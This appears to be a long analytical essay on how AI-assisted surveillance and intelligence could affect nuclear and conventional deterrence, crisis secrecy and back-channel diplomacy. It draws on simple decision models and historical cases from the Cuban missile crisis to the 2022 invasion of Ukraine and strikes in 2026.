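Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. One group of participants, mostly nuclear experts, thought AI could enable a state to track an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the hider could always fool the software. Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system could do harm either way, because the opponent only has to believe that it works. Geist later argued that AI would favour hiders, but even if that is true, a state that doesn't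 know it could still panic.

They add that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. The model helps to explain why. Suppose Blue has ten launchers, and Red believes it has a 99% chance of destroying each one when the true figure is 90%. Red would think it had about a 90% chance of destroying all ten, when the true chance was only about 35%. If Red's loss is zero when it destroys every launcher and 100 when any survive, it will put *A* at about 10 when it is really about 65. With *B* at 100, Red would strike when it thought an attack 10% likely, though it ought to wait until the likelihood passed 65%. Blue would have good reason to fear the system even though it would probably fail to destroy every launcher.

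A system that obviously didn't work wouldn't tempt anyone to attack. One that worked perfectly might tempt Red and would be very dangerous to Blue, but Red would at least be right about the consequences of attacking. Whether the flawed system is worse overall depends on how badly Red misjudges it and how strongly Blue reacts.

Rivals can't easily correct each other's mistakes. Blue can't inspect Red's software, and Red won't reveal how well it works. Red may even want Blue to overestimate the software, since Blue may make concessions if it feels exposed. A denial doesn't help much either, because Red would deny having such a system whether or not it had one. Geist and Lohn describe Russian military writers as inclined to assume the worst about current and future American capabilities.

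A state can misjudge its own system too. Horowitz suggests that people often expect too much of a new technology at first, then too little, and finally learn from experience what it can do. Overconfidence is most dangerous in the first stage, when a military may think AI lets it see enough to take chances in a crisis.

Overconfidence can affect the people who watch the screens. In a monitoring task run by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq war, misplaced trust in the Patriot air defence system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft.

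The operators in these cases had seconds or minutes to decide. A president considering a nuclear strike would probably be more suspicious of the system, but would depend on reports from people who had worked with it for months and might have come to trust it.

Not every technology follows Horowitz's three stages. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and people's expectations of them rose steadily too. Military AI may go through the stages repeatedly, because it improves so fast that officers may have barely learned the faults of one system when they receive the next. Underconfidence can also do damage, because an officer who distrusts a good warning system may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

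### When watching calms a crisis

The same sensors can also show that an attack is not coming. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Schelling found the plan unusual because the United States would benefit both from learning whether the Soviet Union was preparing an attack and from letting Soviet observers see for themselves that the United States was not.

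In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) similarly expects better intelligence analysis to help stability where it leads to better-informed decisions, though tracking a rival's retaliatory forces could upset it. How much reassurance a state gets depends on whether an attack would be visible in advance. Suppose Red puts the chance of a Blue attack at 35%. Red's satellites have a 90% chance of seeing signs of an attack if Blue is preparing one, and a 5% chance of seeing misleading signs if it isn't. If Red sees no signs, its estimate falls to about 5%, far below its threshold of 30%.

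But some forces are always ready to fire. If Blue could attack with submarines already at sea and missiles already on alert, Red might have only a 30% chance of seeing any preparations. Seeing nothing would then lower Red's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 35% to about 28%, which would do little to reassure it. Surveillance is therefore less reassuring about a sudden nuclear attack than about a slow one, such as an invasion that requires troops to gather at a border first.

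Letting an adversary watch can also reveal too much. If Red can see a missile truck parked in its garrison, it knows that Blue isn't preparing to use the missile, but it also knows where to aim. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large part of the B-36 bomber force, then the main American means of retaliation. If Soviet inspectors had been watching the airfields, Moscow would have known that the bombers were grounded that day. The United States was better off if Moscow knew only that such things could happen. Having its trucks watched is less dangerous for a state that also has submarines nobody can find.

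Schelling distinguished between catching a state that is hiding an attack and helping an innocent state prove its innocence. An inspector trying to catch a cheat can search for months and draw some comfort from finding nothing. In a crisis there may be only hours, so an innocent state needs to show quickly what its forces are doing. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko once described how meteors or interference on a radar screen could send Soviet bombers towards the United States. American bombers take off towards the Soviet Union, and each fleet takes the other as proof that an attack has begun. Both governments would want to recall their bombers, but each would need to see the other's bombers turn back.

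AI could help in such a case by checking thousands of images and radar tracks in minutes. Horowitz adds that recognizing sooner whether a reported launch is real could give leaders more time to think. That benefit disappears if a government uses the time saved to launch sooner.

Geist and Lohn think better intelligence could even allow states to make do with smaller arsenals, but only if the rivals have roughly equal access to it, don't want to attack, and have good reason to trust their analysis. If only Red has it, Red may become calmer while Blue becomes more afraid, and Red's calm won't last if Blue puts its missiles on alert. An aggressive state that feels sure it can predict its rival's response may also risk a provocation it would otherwise have avoided.

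### When the same systems serve conventional and nuclear war

A military often has good conventional reasons to watch or attack something its opponent also needs for nuclear war. Specialists call this mixing of conventional and nuclear systems "entanglement".

Suppose Blue has 100 missile trucks that look the same from above, 70 with conventional missiles and 30 with nuclear ones. Red uses AI to hunt the trucks because the conventional missiles are hitting its airfields. If Red destroys 60 trucks at random, it will destroy about 18 of the nuclear ones. Red may think it is fighting a conventional war, but Blue has lost about 60% of its nuclear missiles and may reasonably wonder whether Red is trying to disarm it.

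Better recognition could help if it let Red tell the two kinds of truck apart and spare the nuclear ones. But this might not reassure Blue, because Red could use the same ability to target only the nuclear trucks. Red could also threaten to destroy them with conventional weapons, which Geist and Lohn consider especially destabilising because a threat of conventional attack is more credible than a nuclear threat.

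Warning systems create a similar problem. Carnegie Endowment research cites radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska that both warn of missile attacks and support missile defence. If Russia hit some of them with conventional weapons to weaken those defences, the United States would also lose some of its ability to detect incoming nuclear missiles. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems in a conventional war, and that even limited strikes could make it harder for the United States to monitor a nuclear attack.

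Acton identifies two ways in which a conventional attack on American warning systems could lead to nuclear use, even if the United States did not fear losing its ability to retaliate. American leaders might mistake the attack for the first step of a nuclear attack. Or they might worry that losing the systems would make damage limitation impossible, which means destroying some of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can hit American cities. They might then feel that they had to act at once.

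In a later preface, Acton stresses that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of the ability to retaliate, and that damage limitation would almost certainly fail. But the United States openly plans for damage-limitation operations, and its political leaders might not understand how poorly those operations would work. Here too, a false belief in their own country's abilities would be enough to do harm.

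Spying on these systems could also cause alarm, because an intruder who breaks into a warning network to learn how it works may look very much like one preparing to shut it down. AI makes it easier to break into computers, so a state may find more intruders in its networks during a crisis and have little time to work out what each one wants.

*Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, a paper from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that weapons able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads are less dangerous than often feared. It notes that states have attacked such weapons without causing a nuclear war. Mixing nuclear and conventional weapons can also strengthen deterrence, because an attacker doesn't know how many of the targets are nuclear and may decide that attacking any of them is too risky. In the example of the 100 trucks, an attacker would have to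 find all 100 to be sure of destroying Blue's 30 nuclear-armed ones.

Ukraine's war with Russia offers some support for this view. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 Ukraine destroyed or damaged Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. If China or Russia attacked American warning satellites, American leaders could not assume that no nuclear strike would follow.

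## Whether exposure prevents conventional attacks

Invasions take a long time to prepare, so better surveillance might prevent one even if it does little to calm a nuclear crisis. An attacker that can't count on surprise has to expect the defender to mobilise and the defender's allies to send weapons, and may decide the attack is no longer worth making.

### The case for deterrence by detection

Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, in *Deterrence by Detection*, worried that China or Russia could seize allied territory before the United States had time to respond, leaving it to reverse a completed conquest. They proposed constantly watching the most exposed areas with drones the United States already owned. The drones aren't stealthy, which helps, because surveillance can deter only an attacker who knows about it. General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, wanted to convince opponents that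 "there's nothing they can do that we're not going to see".

Exposure deters some attackers but not others. Suppose an attacker values a conquest at 100 and expects losses equivalent to 60 from the war, whether it wins or not. With surprise it has an 80% chance of winning, so attacking is worth 20 on average. Without surprise the chance falls to 50% and attacking is worth −10, so exposure deters it. But if the attacker expects a 90% chance of winning even without surprise, attacking is still worth 30, and exposure does not deter it.

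Trachtenberg (2023), in *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"*, argues that exposure alone won't stop a government that thinks it has more to gain than to lose from aggression. One of Trachtenberg's examples is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a 1972 treaty on missile defence. Exposing the radar did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating, though it admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

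### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

By October 2021 American intelligence agencies thought a large Russian attack on Ukraine was likely. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how the Biden administration shared its evidence with allies and then published some of it. Commercial satellite images and social media posts let outsiders check the claims about troops. In early November President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin of the consequences of an invasion. Putin therefore knew that Washington had seen the preparations, but he still invaded more than three months later.

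The troops were easy to see, but it was hard to tell whether Putin had decided to invade. Burns left Moscow believing that he had, but in December Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the intelligence showed that he had not. Ukraine also misjudged the direction of the attack. Its planners expected the main attack in the eastern region of Donbas and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion, so Russian troops there outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1 when the invasion began.

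Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, doubted the warnings and feared that repeating them would wreck the economy. Several NATO governments thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt at intimidation. French military intelligence correctly judged that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", but wrongly expected this to deter Putin. After a month of briefings, the allies agreed to start planning in case the Americans were correct. Britain and the United States used the time to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons.

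In *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, Riemer (2022) concluded that the disclosures failed to deter the Kremlin but helped to unite other governments against it. Jones thinks they probably also disrupted and delayed Russian operations. Trachtenberg treats the invasion as proof that deterrence by detection is a fallacy. This case doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin expected sanctions and thought Russia could survive them. Putin learned from the disclosures that others knew about his plan, but they gave him little reason to think it would fail.

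Putin expected a quick victory, so evidence of how hard Ukraine would fight might have been a better deterrent than exposing his plans. But American analysts could hardly have persuaded him, because they also thought Kyiv could fall within days.

### Ukraine's attack on Kursk

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. They advanced almost 19 miles within a week, although drones were by then monitoring much of the front. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces experimenting with innovative techniques in Kursk region* cites Russian documents, seen by The Guardian, suggesting that the authorities had known of the threat for months. Russia's border units still had only 60% to 70% of their troops.

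According to New Lines Magazine's *How Ukraine Caught Putin's Forces Off Guard in Kursk and Why*, a person close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, had dismissed intelligence warnings that Ukrainian forces were gathering near the border. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but it is consistent with Russia's thin defences there. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine managed to use momentum and launched incursion into Russia's Kursk Oblast* (2024) quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which concluded that an army can see where an enemy is massing without reliably knowing what the enemy intends.

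A public warning from Ukraine, sincere or not, also made its reinforcements look defensive. In May, Ukraine's military intelligence chief had said that Russia planned to attack the neighbouring Sumy region, according to Reuters' *How Russia looked the wrong way as Ukraine invaded* (2024). Reuters could not confirm that such a plan existed.

Ukraine protected its intentions by telling very few people. TRADOC's *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (2024), a US Army analysis, reports that General Oleksandr Syrskyi planned the attack with a few senior officers, probably face to face, and that soldiers learned of it only hours beforehand.

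Telling soldiers about an attack only shortly before it begins makes a leak much less likely. Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 0.01% chance per day of giving it away. If ten planners know for 60 days, the chance of a leak is about 6%. If 10,000 soldiers also knew for that long, there would be about 60 leaks on average. If the soldiers are told six hours before the attack, the chance that one of them leaks it is about 22%, and the leak would give the enemy at most six hours' warning.

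### The capture of Maduro

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela, and in November it sent the carrier Gerald R. Ford to the Caribbean. MizarVision claims to have seen the escalation months ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that another Chinese company, Jing'an, claims to have followed American B-52 bombers on patrol near Venezuela in October. Yet the raid on 3 January 2026 surprised the Chinese government, whose envoy had met Nicolás Maduro in Caracas only hours earlier.

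The companies may have exaggerated, but Beijing could have been surprised even if their claims were true. Ships and bombers near Venezuela could have meant a blockade, air strikes, a raid or a bluff. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that the force had been ready since early December and had waited for the right conditions, including the weather. So even someone who had read the plan in December could not have known the date.

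Maduro seems to have understood the danger. The New York Times reported in December that he kept changing where he slept. This makes a raid harder, but nobody can keep a whole security force fully alert for months, and the Americans could choose when to strike.

### The opening strikes on Iran

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, anyone who saw MizarVision's posts could count some of the aircraft gathering at bases in the region. The pictures did not show when the attack would come or what it would hit first. NPR's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026) describes a daytime strike on Iran's leadership in central Tehran that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strike's success suggests that Iran did not expect an attack at that hour, though Khamenei may also have refused to hide.

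Iran's Revolutionary Guards also kept long-range missiles in mountain tunnels, and Iran was able to strike back across the Middle East. But its ability to retaliate did not prevent the attack.

The Americans may have wanted Iran to see at least part of the build-up. A government trying to force concessions has to show its strength, so a force assembled as a threat can look exactly like one assembled for an attack. Once Iran had seen the aircraft, it could have struck them on the ground, but that would have started the war it presumably hoped to avoid.

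### Why timing is harder to see than troops

The four attacks suggest that large forces have become much easier to detect than the decision to use them. Moving an army takes weeks or months, and its fuel, hospitals and vehicles leave traces throughout. Only a few people may know of the decision to attack, and once the troops are in place, the final order can go out a few hours ahead. An attacker would therefore have to hide a build-up for months for it to surprise anyone, but might have to hide the date for only a night.

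The target of an attack can also stay secret, because the same force can often strike in several places. Russian troops north of Kyiv could have been a diversion, and the aircraft in the Middle East could have struck Iran's air defences, missiles or leaders first.

Exposure should work best against an attacker who is weaker than the defender and needs surprise to win. Ukraine was in that position at Kursk, and Russia might have prevented the attack by reinforcing the border. Russia in 2022 and the United States in 2026 had much more military power than their targets, so exposure of their build-ups hurt them less.

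All four attacks happened, so these cases can't show how often exposure prevents an attack. In November 2022 the United States published intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack came. General Frank McKenzie, a former commander of American forces in the Middle East, and a colleague counted this as a possible success for deterrence by detection. But Iran may never have intended to attack, and the lack of an attack isn't enough to distinguish successful deterrence from a false alarm.

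AI contributed little to what observers saw. American spies, intercepted communications and satellites revealed Russia's plans in 2021, and the public could follow the build-up in commercial images. The accounts of Kursk give no indication that AI exposed the Ukrainian force. For Venezuela, the only evidence of AI's role is the Chinese companies' claims, and in the Middle East, AI mainly labeled aircraft that were already visible.

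*The Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on intelligence in modern war, predicts that AI will deliver more of the same information faster unless it can also interpret an enemy's intentions. The essay suggests that it may be able to, because software would weigh Russia's record of broken agreements without wishful thinking. That might have helped those who doubted in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine. But the French had good reason to think an invasion would be a disaster for Russia, and a machine might have wrongly concluded from the same reasoning that Russia wouldn't invade.

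### How repeated alarms dull warning

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Western officials suggested that it might attack on 20 January or 16 February. Each wrong date gave doubters another reason to discount the next warning. In January Zelensky asked Biden to tone down the warnings because they were causing panic in the markets. In 1973, Israel similarly prepared for an Egyptian attack in May that did not come, then reacted too slowly when Egypt attacked in October.

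Ignoring alarms can be reasonable for a government that can't afford to respond to them all. Suppose a rival masses troops four times a year but attacks once every five years, so one build-up in 20 leads to an attack. Mobilising costs the defender $1 billion each time, and being ready saves it $15 billion if an attack comes. Mobilising then saves an average of $0.75 billion per alarm, less than the $1 billion it costs. A government that counted only money would not mobilise for any of the 20 alarms, including the one followed by an attack.

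If AI could rule out half of the false alarms, almost one in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. Mobilising would then save about $1.4 billion per alarm and be worth the cost. But AI may instead add false alarms by detecting small exercises that analysts used to miss. An attacker can also hold more exercises, so that the defender gets used to seeing troops at the border.

### What a state gains by revealing a capability

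Exposing Russia's attack plan did not deter it, but showing an attacker that its attack would fail might work better. That may mean revealing a secret weapon. Green and Long consider this safest when the owner could replace the weapon and the opponent would struggle to counter it.

CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s known from East German intelligence sources, was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. There was a strong case for keeping it secret, because the United States had nothing else like it and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

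In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen. Changing the Soviet system would have been expensive, and the air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the change.

Most earlier research held that states have little reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long (*Conceal or Reveal*, 2020) argue that revealing them can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, because a state may never use a secret weapon in battle but can benefit for years if a rival knows about it. Their main evidence is one extended case, American efforts against Soviet submarines, so the argument is plausible but not well tested.

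Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, examined crises, when the temptation to keep a military advantage is stronger. They found that a state might still reveal a capability to substitute for military action, reduce the risk in a contest of nerves, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

A state can sometimes get both benefits. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details. Holmes adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail in war. Secrecy also makes planning harder. Green and Long quote an American war-gamer who called secret weapons "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work.

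### When AI takes the choice away

A rival that uses AI to search its own software and radios for flaws may find one that a secret weapon exploits, and the weapon's owner may never learn of the discovery. Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on what the rival can do about the flaw and who knows it has been found.

Suppose Red and Blue are the two states in Fearon's $100 example, where war costs each side $20. Red has a secret weapon that gives it a 95% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than $75. Blue doesn't know about the weapon and thinks the odds are even. It values war at $30 and will let Red have no more than $70, so they can't agree.

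If Blue's AI discovers the weapon but finds no defence, Blue realises that it would almost certainly lose, so it accepts Red's demand and there is no war. Red gets the same benefit as if it had chosen to reveal the weapon.

If Blue repairs the flaw and Red finds out, both sides know the odds are even. Any division that gives Red between $30 and $70 is now better for both than war.

The danger is greatest if Blue repairs the flaw and Red doesn't know. Red still demands $75 and Blue still refuses to give more than $70, so Red attacks with a weapon that no longer works. Blue could announce the repair, but Red may think it's a bluff, and a demonstration could help Red find another way in.

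Red may also attack because it fears losing its advantage. If it expects Blue's AI to find the flaw within a year, it can use the weapon now at 95% odds or bargain later at even odds. Blue can promise not to exploit its stronger position next year, but Red has little reason to believe it. Red may attack for this reason even if Blue isn't close to finding the flaw, as long as Red thinks it is.

Revealing the weapon also becomes more attractive, because a state has much less military advantage to lose by showing a weapon that would otherwise stay secret for one year than one that would stay secret for ten. AI could also make weapons easier to replace, which favours revealing them. But it could help opponents develop countermeasures faster, and a weapon they can disable within weeks of seeing it won't deter anyone for long.

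## Secret talks and the control of escalation

A state may gain by showing a rival its weapons, but leaders who want to end a crisis often have to hide how they are doing it. Secrecy lets them make a concession without public humiliation. It lets them threaten a rival privately, so that the rival can give way without seeming weak. It also lets them ignore a hostile act that they would have to answer if their own public knew about it. Often the rival already knows the secret, and the two governments are hiding it from everyone else.

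### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a secret concession. On 27 October 1962, ten days before US congressional elections, Moscow publicly demanded that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The 15 Jupiter missiles were nearly obsolete, and President Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think the trade fair. Several of them objected that NATO allies would see the United States as giving up Turkey's defence to protect itself.

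That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that the missiles could leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the president could not say so in public. The United States publicly offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles.

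Fewer than ten Americans knew about the promise at the time, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that set out the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying that such letters could become public and wreck his political career. The missiles left Turkey by the end of April 1963, and senior officials told Congress that there had been no deal. Six of President Kennedy's former advisers confirmed the promise in a joint statement in Time magazine in 1982.

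It is harder to say how much the secrecy mattered. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he heard Dobrynin's report. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way to accept the trade openly, by having the United Nations propose it. The crisis might therefore have ended peacefully even if the promise had leaked, though both Kennedys behaved as if a leak would do serious damage. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev, because the world saw him retreat but not what he got in return.

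### Threats that a rival can accept quietly

A leader who makes a threat in public and then backs down looks weak at home, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Özyurt (2014) describes the conventional wisdom that a firm public stand gives a leader an advantage in a crisis, because leaders with more to lose by backing down are less likely to bluff.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, pointed out that the government receiving a threat has an audience too. A public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down, but it also makes giving way more humiliating for the recipient. Kurizaki modelled a crisis with an audience on each side and found that a private threat of limited credibility can work as well as a fully credible public one.

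Suppose a rival threatens war unless a government cancels an arms sale. War would do the government 60 units of harm. Cancelling the sale would do 20 if the government can give another reason for it, and 50 if its public knows that it gave in. If the rival makes the threat privately and the government thinks there is a 50% chance that it is serious, refusing would do 30 units of harm on average, so the government cancels. If the rival makes the threat publicly, the government might raise its estimate to 80%. Refusing would then do 48 units of harm on average and cancelling would do 50, so the government refuses, even though it thinks war is likely.

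Kurizaki illustrates the argument with a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge met to settle it. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he was ready to take the disputed land by force if the tribunal failed to agree. The English judge voted with the Americans, and Britain never had to give in to a public ultimatum. Many historians think the Americans had the stronger legal case, so the threat may not have decided the result.

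Private threats work less well when secrets are likely to leak. In the arms-sale example, the government gives way only if it sees no more than a one-in-three chance that its public would find out why it cancelled the sale. Suppose it has to hide the reason for two years, until an election. If the risk of a leak is 1% a month, the risk over two years is 21%, and the government still gives way. At 2% a month, the two-year risk is 38%, and it refuses. AI could therefore do harm without exposing most secret concessions, because a small increase in the monthly risk could make a government choose confrontation instead of conceding in secret.

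### Whether anyone believes private words

All of this assumes that the government takes the private threat at least half seriously. Trager (2024) accepts in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that between bitter enemies, a threat made only in words sometimes has no effect. But scholars have found several reasons why private words can still be convincing. One, which Trager credits to Anne Sartori, is that states need a reputation for honesty in later bargaining.

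Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min used text-analysis software to study more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They measured, week by week, how determined the Soviet Union sounded in private and in public, and how determined the White House believed it was. Material Soviet actions changed the White House's view the most, followed by private statements and then public ones.

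Katagiri and Min think this happened because officials could not keep up with all the public statements, many of them meant for other audiences, while private messages were rare and clear. If so, private messages could lose some of their advantage once AI sorts the public ones. The study covers only one crisis, and another event may have influenced both the Soviet messages and the White House's opinions in the same week.

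A survey experiment had the opposite result. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) asked American citizens to judge how firmly countries would stand in a crisis. Public and private threats both made a country seem more likely to stand firm, but public threats worked slightly better. The Berlin documents are better evidence of how governments react, because they record the judgements of officials dealing with a real opponent. Neither study suggests that private threats are ineffective.

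### Promises to an enemy

Leaders also use secret talks to assure an enemy that they mean no harm. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that these assurances can be credible when the leader faces strong opposition at home. If the leader cheats, the enemy can retaliate by revealing the talks, which would anger the leader's public. A leader who intended to cheat would therefore have good reason not to give the assurance.

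In Beijing in 1972, President Nixon privately assured Chinese leaders that the United States would not support independence for Taiwan, a promise that would have angered many in his own party. In 1993, Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization held secret talks in Norway that led to the first Oslo accord. Israeli law had banned contact with the organisation until that January.

If AI made outsiders more likely to discover secret talks, leaders would take a bigger risk by starting them. That should make their promises more convincing, but fewer leaders would dare to start. Once the talks came out, the enemy also could no longer punish a leader for cheating by revealing them.

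If AI makes hostile plans harder to hide, states should also find it easier to reassure each other through friendly public statements. *Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a friendly public line, because a hostile state would have to give something up to keep the same line while secretly planning the opposite.

### The air war that neither side mentioned

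From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. Their aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the front line and the sea, where the Americans might have captured them. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) cites an estimate that the Soviet Union sent 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly or work in air defence. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft, far more than American records show.

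The American government saw through the disguise. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes American intelligence memos from 1951 and 1952 that described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union, in which Russians flew more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. The government kept this secret. As late as 1983, the US Air Force's official history of the war suggested that the pilots were Chinese, according to The Washington Times (2003).

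The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) using an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. In a covert war, rivals can go beyond the usual limits "backstage", where their publics can't see them and demand a response. If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have faced calls to strike back at the Soviet Union. An American official later recalled a government paper that recommended silence for this reason. Shulsky (2019), reviewing Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018), adds that each side's silence also showed the other that it wanted to keep the war limited.

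Carson's book applies the theory to wars from Spain in the 1930s to Afghanistan in the 1980s. By Carson's count, the theory correctly explains 12 of 16 interventions. In the roundtable, John Schuessler asks why hawks at home would have so much influence if a wider war would be as disastrous as the theory assumes. Dan Reiter adds that the size of the task matters. China needed a huge army to drive the Americans back in Korea and could not have hidden it. But Carson's theory explains the American silence better than a simple wish for military advantage does, because a government that wanted only military advantage would have no reason to keep its enemy's secret.

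Winter-Levy thinks Carson says too little about satellites, smartphones and private investigators, which make covert wars much harder to hide. A pilot shot down today might appear in a video within an hour, and software might match the pilot's face to an old school photograph. Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets, which are widely known but not officially acknowledged.

Some evidence suggests that governments can contain a clash even after it is exposed. In February 2018 American forces killed Russian mercenaries in a battle near Khasham in Syria, and journalists and online investigators soon named some of the dead. Moscow played down the losses, Washington didn't press the point, and the fighting did not spread. But the mercenaries worked for a private company, which gave Moscow an excuse it would not have had if the dead had been air force pilots.

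### Pictures that governments did not release

A company may publish a rival's secret that a government wants to ignore. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) uses the term "disclosure decision" for the choice of whether, when and how to release sensitive facts. After meeting Kim Jong-un in 2018, President Trump said that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports showed commercial satellite images of 13 hidden North Korean missile bases.

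*Information Disclosure* (Lin-Greenberg 2024) describes two experiments that Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos included in a survey of 2,067 Americans in January 2020. In one, people read that the president had accused a rival of speeding up its nuclear weapons programme and preparing to test a missile that could hit the United States. They then read that the CIA, the satellite company Planet or the Brookings Institution had released images of the rival's facilities that either confirmed or contradicted the accusation. The other tested images that revealed something the government had not acknowledged. The researchers expected these images to increase support for tougher policies.

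The commercial images shifted public opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of similar information from the government depending on what they showed. People rated American intelligence agencies more capable than commercial firms (3.77 against 3.29 on a five-point scale), but also more politicised (3.16 against 2.89 on a four-point scale). So a government that disputes a company's picture can't count on the public to take its side.

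The experiments show that pictures can change what people think after reading a short invented story, but not that a president would escalate a real crisis as a result. The sample also had too many veterans and too few Hispanic and well-off Americans to represent the country.

Public pressure can also push in either direction. In 2021 researchers used Planet's satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. In Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos write that the American military had probably long known about the silos. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a confrontation with Beijing. After the images were published, the US command in charge of nuclear weapons all but confirmed on Twitter that the silos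 existed. China may have wanted the world to see them.

Companies can now publish satellite images quickly. The day after the war with Iran began in 2026, Planet sent journalists images of places that air strikes had hit, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Planet later withheld its images of the region, but a government in a crisis can't count on every company to do the same.

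### Rivals, allies and the public

The harm a leak does depends on what the secret is and who learns it. In Korea it did no harm for the rival to know, and it may even have helped, because each side could see that the other was holding back. It is much more damaging for a rival to learn the least a government would accept in a negotiation.

Allies matter when a concession comes at their expense, as Turkey's government would have thought the one in 1962 did. *To Disclose or Deceive* examines why governments planning to use force share their secret plans with a partner in full, share only part of them, conceal them or lie about them. The choice depends on whether a government needs the partner's help, whether it expects to get that help, and what the consequences of deceiving the partner would be. An ally with good AI is more likely to catch a lie, which gives governments a reason to consult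 allies earlier, but also to abandon deals that an ally would try to block.

An ally that learns a secret may still keep it. Fidel Castro discovered the bargain over Turkey on a visit to the Soviet Union in 1963, when Khrushchev read some of his own correspondence aloud to him. Castro was angry that Moscow had traded Cuba's missiles without asking him, but he did not reveal the bargain at the time.

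A leak to the public is the hardest to contain, because a president can privately offer an unhappy ally other weapons but can't negotiate with millions of voters.

### October 1962 with AI

The table sets the recorded events of 1962 beside guesses about a similar crisis today.

| Documented in 1962 | Conjecture for a crisis with AI |
|---|---|
| Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles from the public from 16 to 22 October while his advisers debated. | A company's software finds the launch sites in a commercial image, and the company publishes it on the first day. |
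| Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin on the evening of 27 October. | Somebody tracks a phone or a car and reveals the meeting, but not what the two men said. |
| Dobrynin reported the promise to Moscow by cable. | Turkey manages to read the cable and protests to its allies. |
| Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October without mentioning Turkey. | The promise leaks before he answers. Kennedy denies it, and Khrushchev wonders whether it still stands. |
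| The United States removed its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963. | Software connects the removal with the withdrawal from Cuba, and journalists ask about a deal. |

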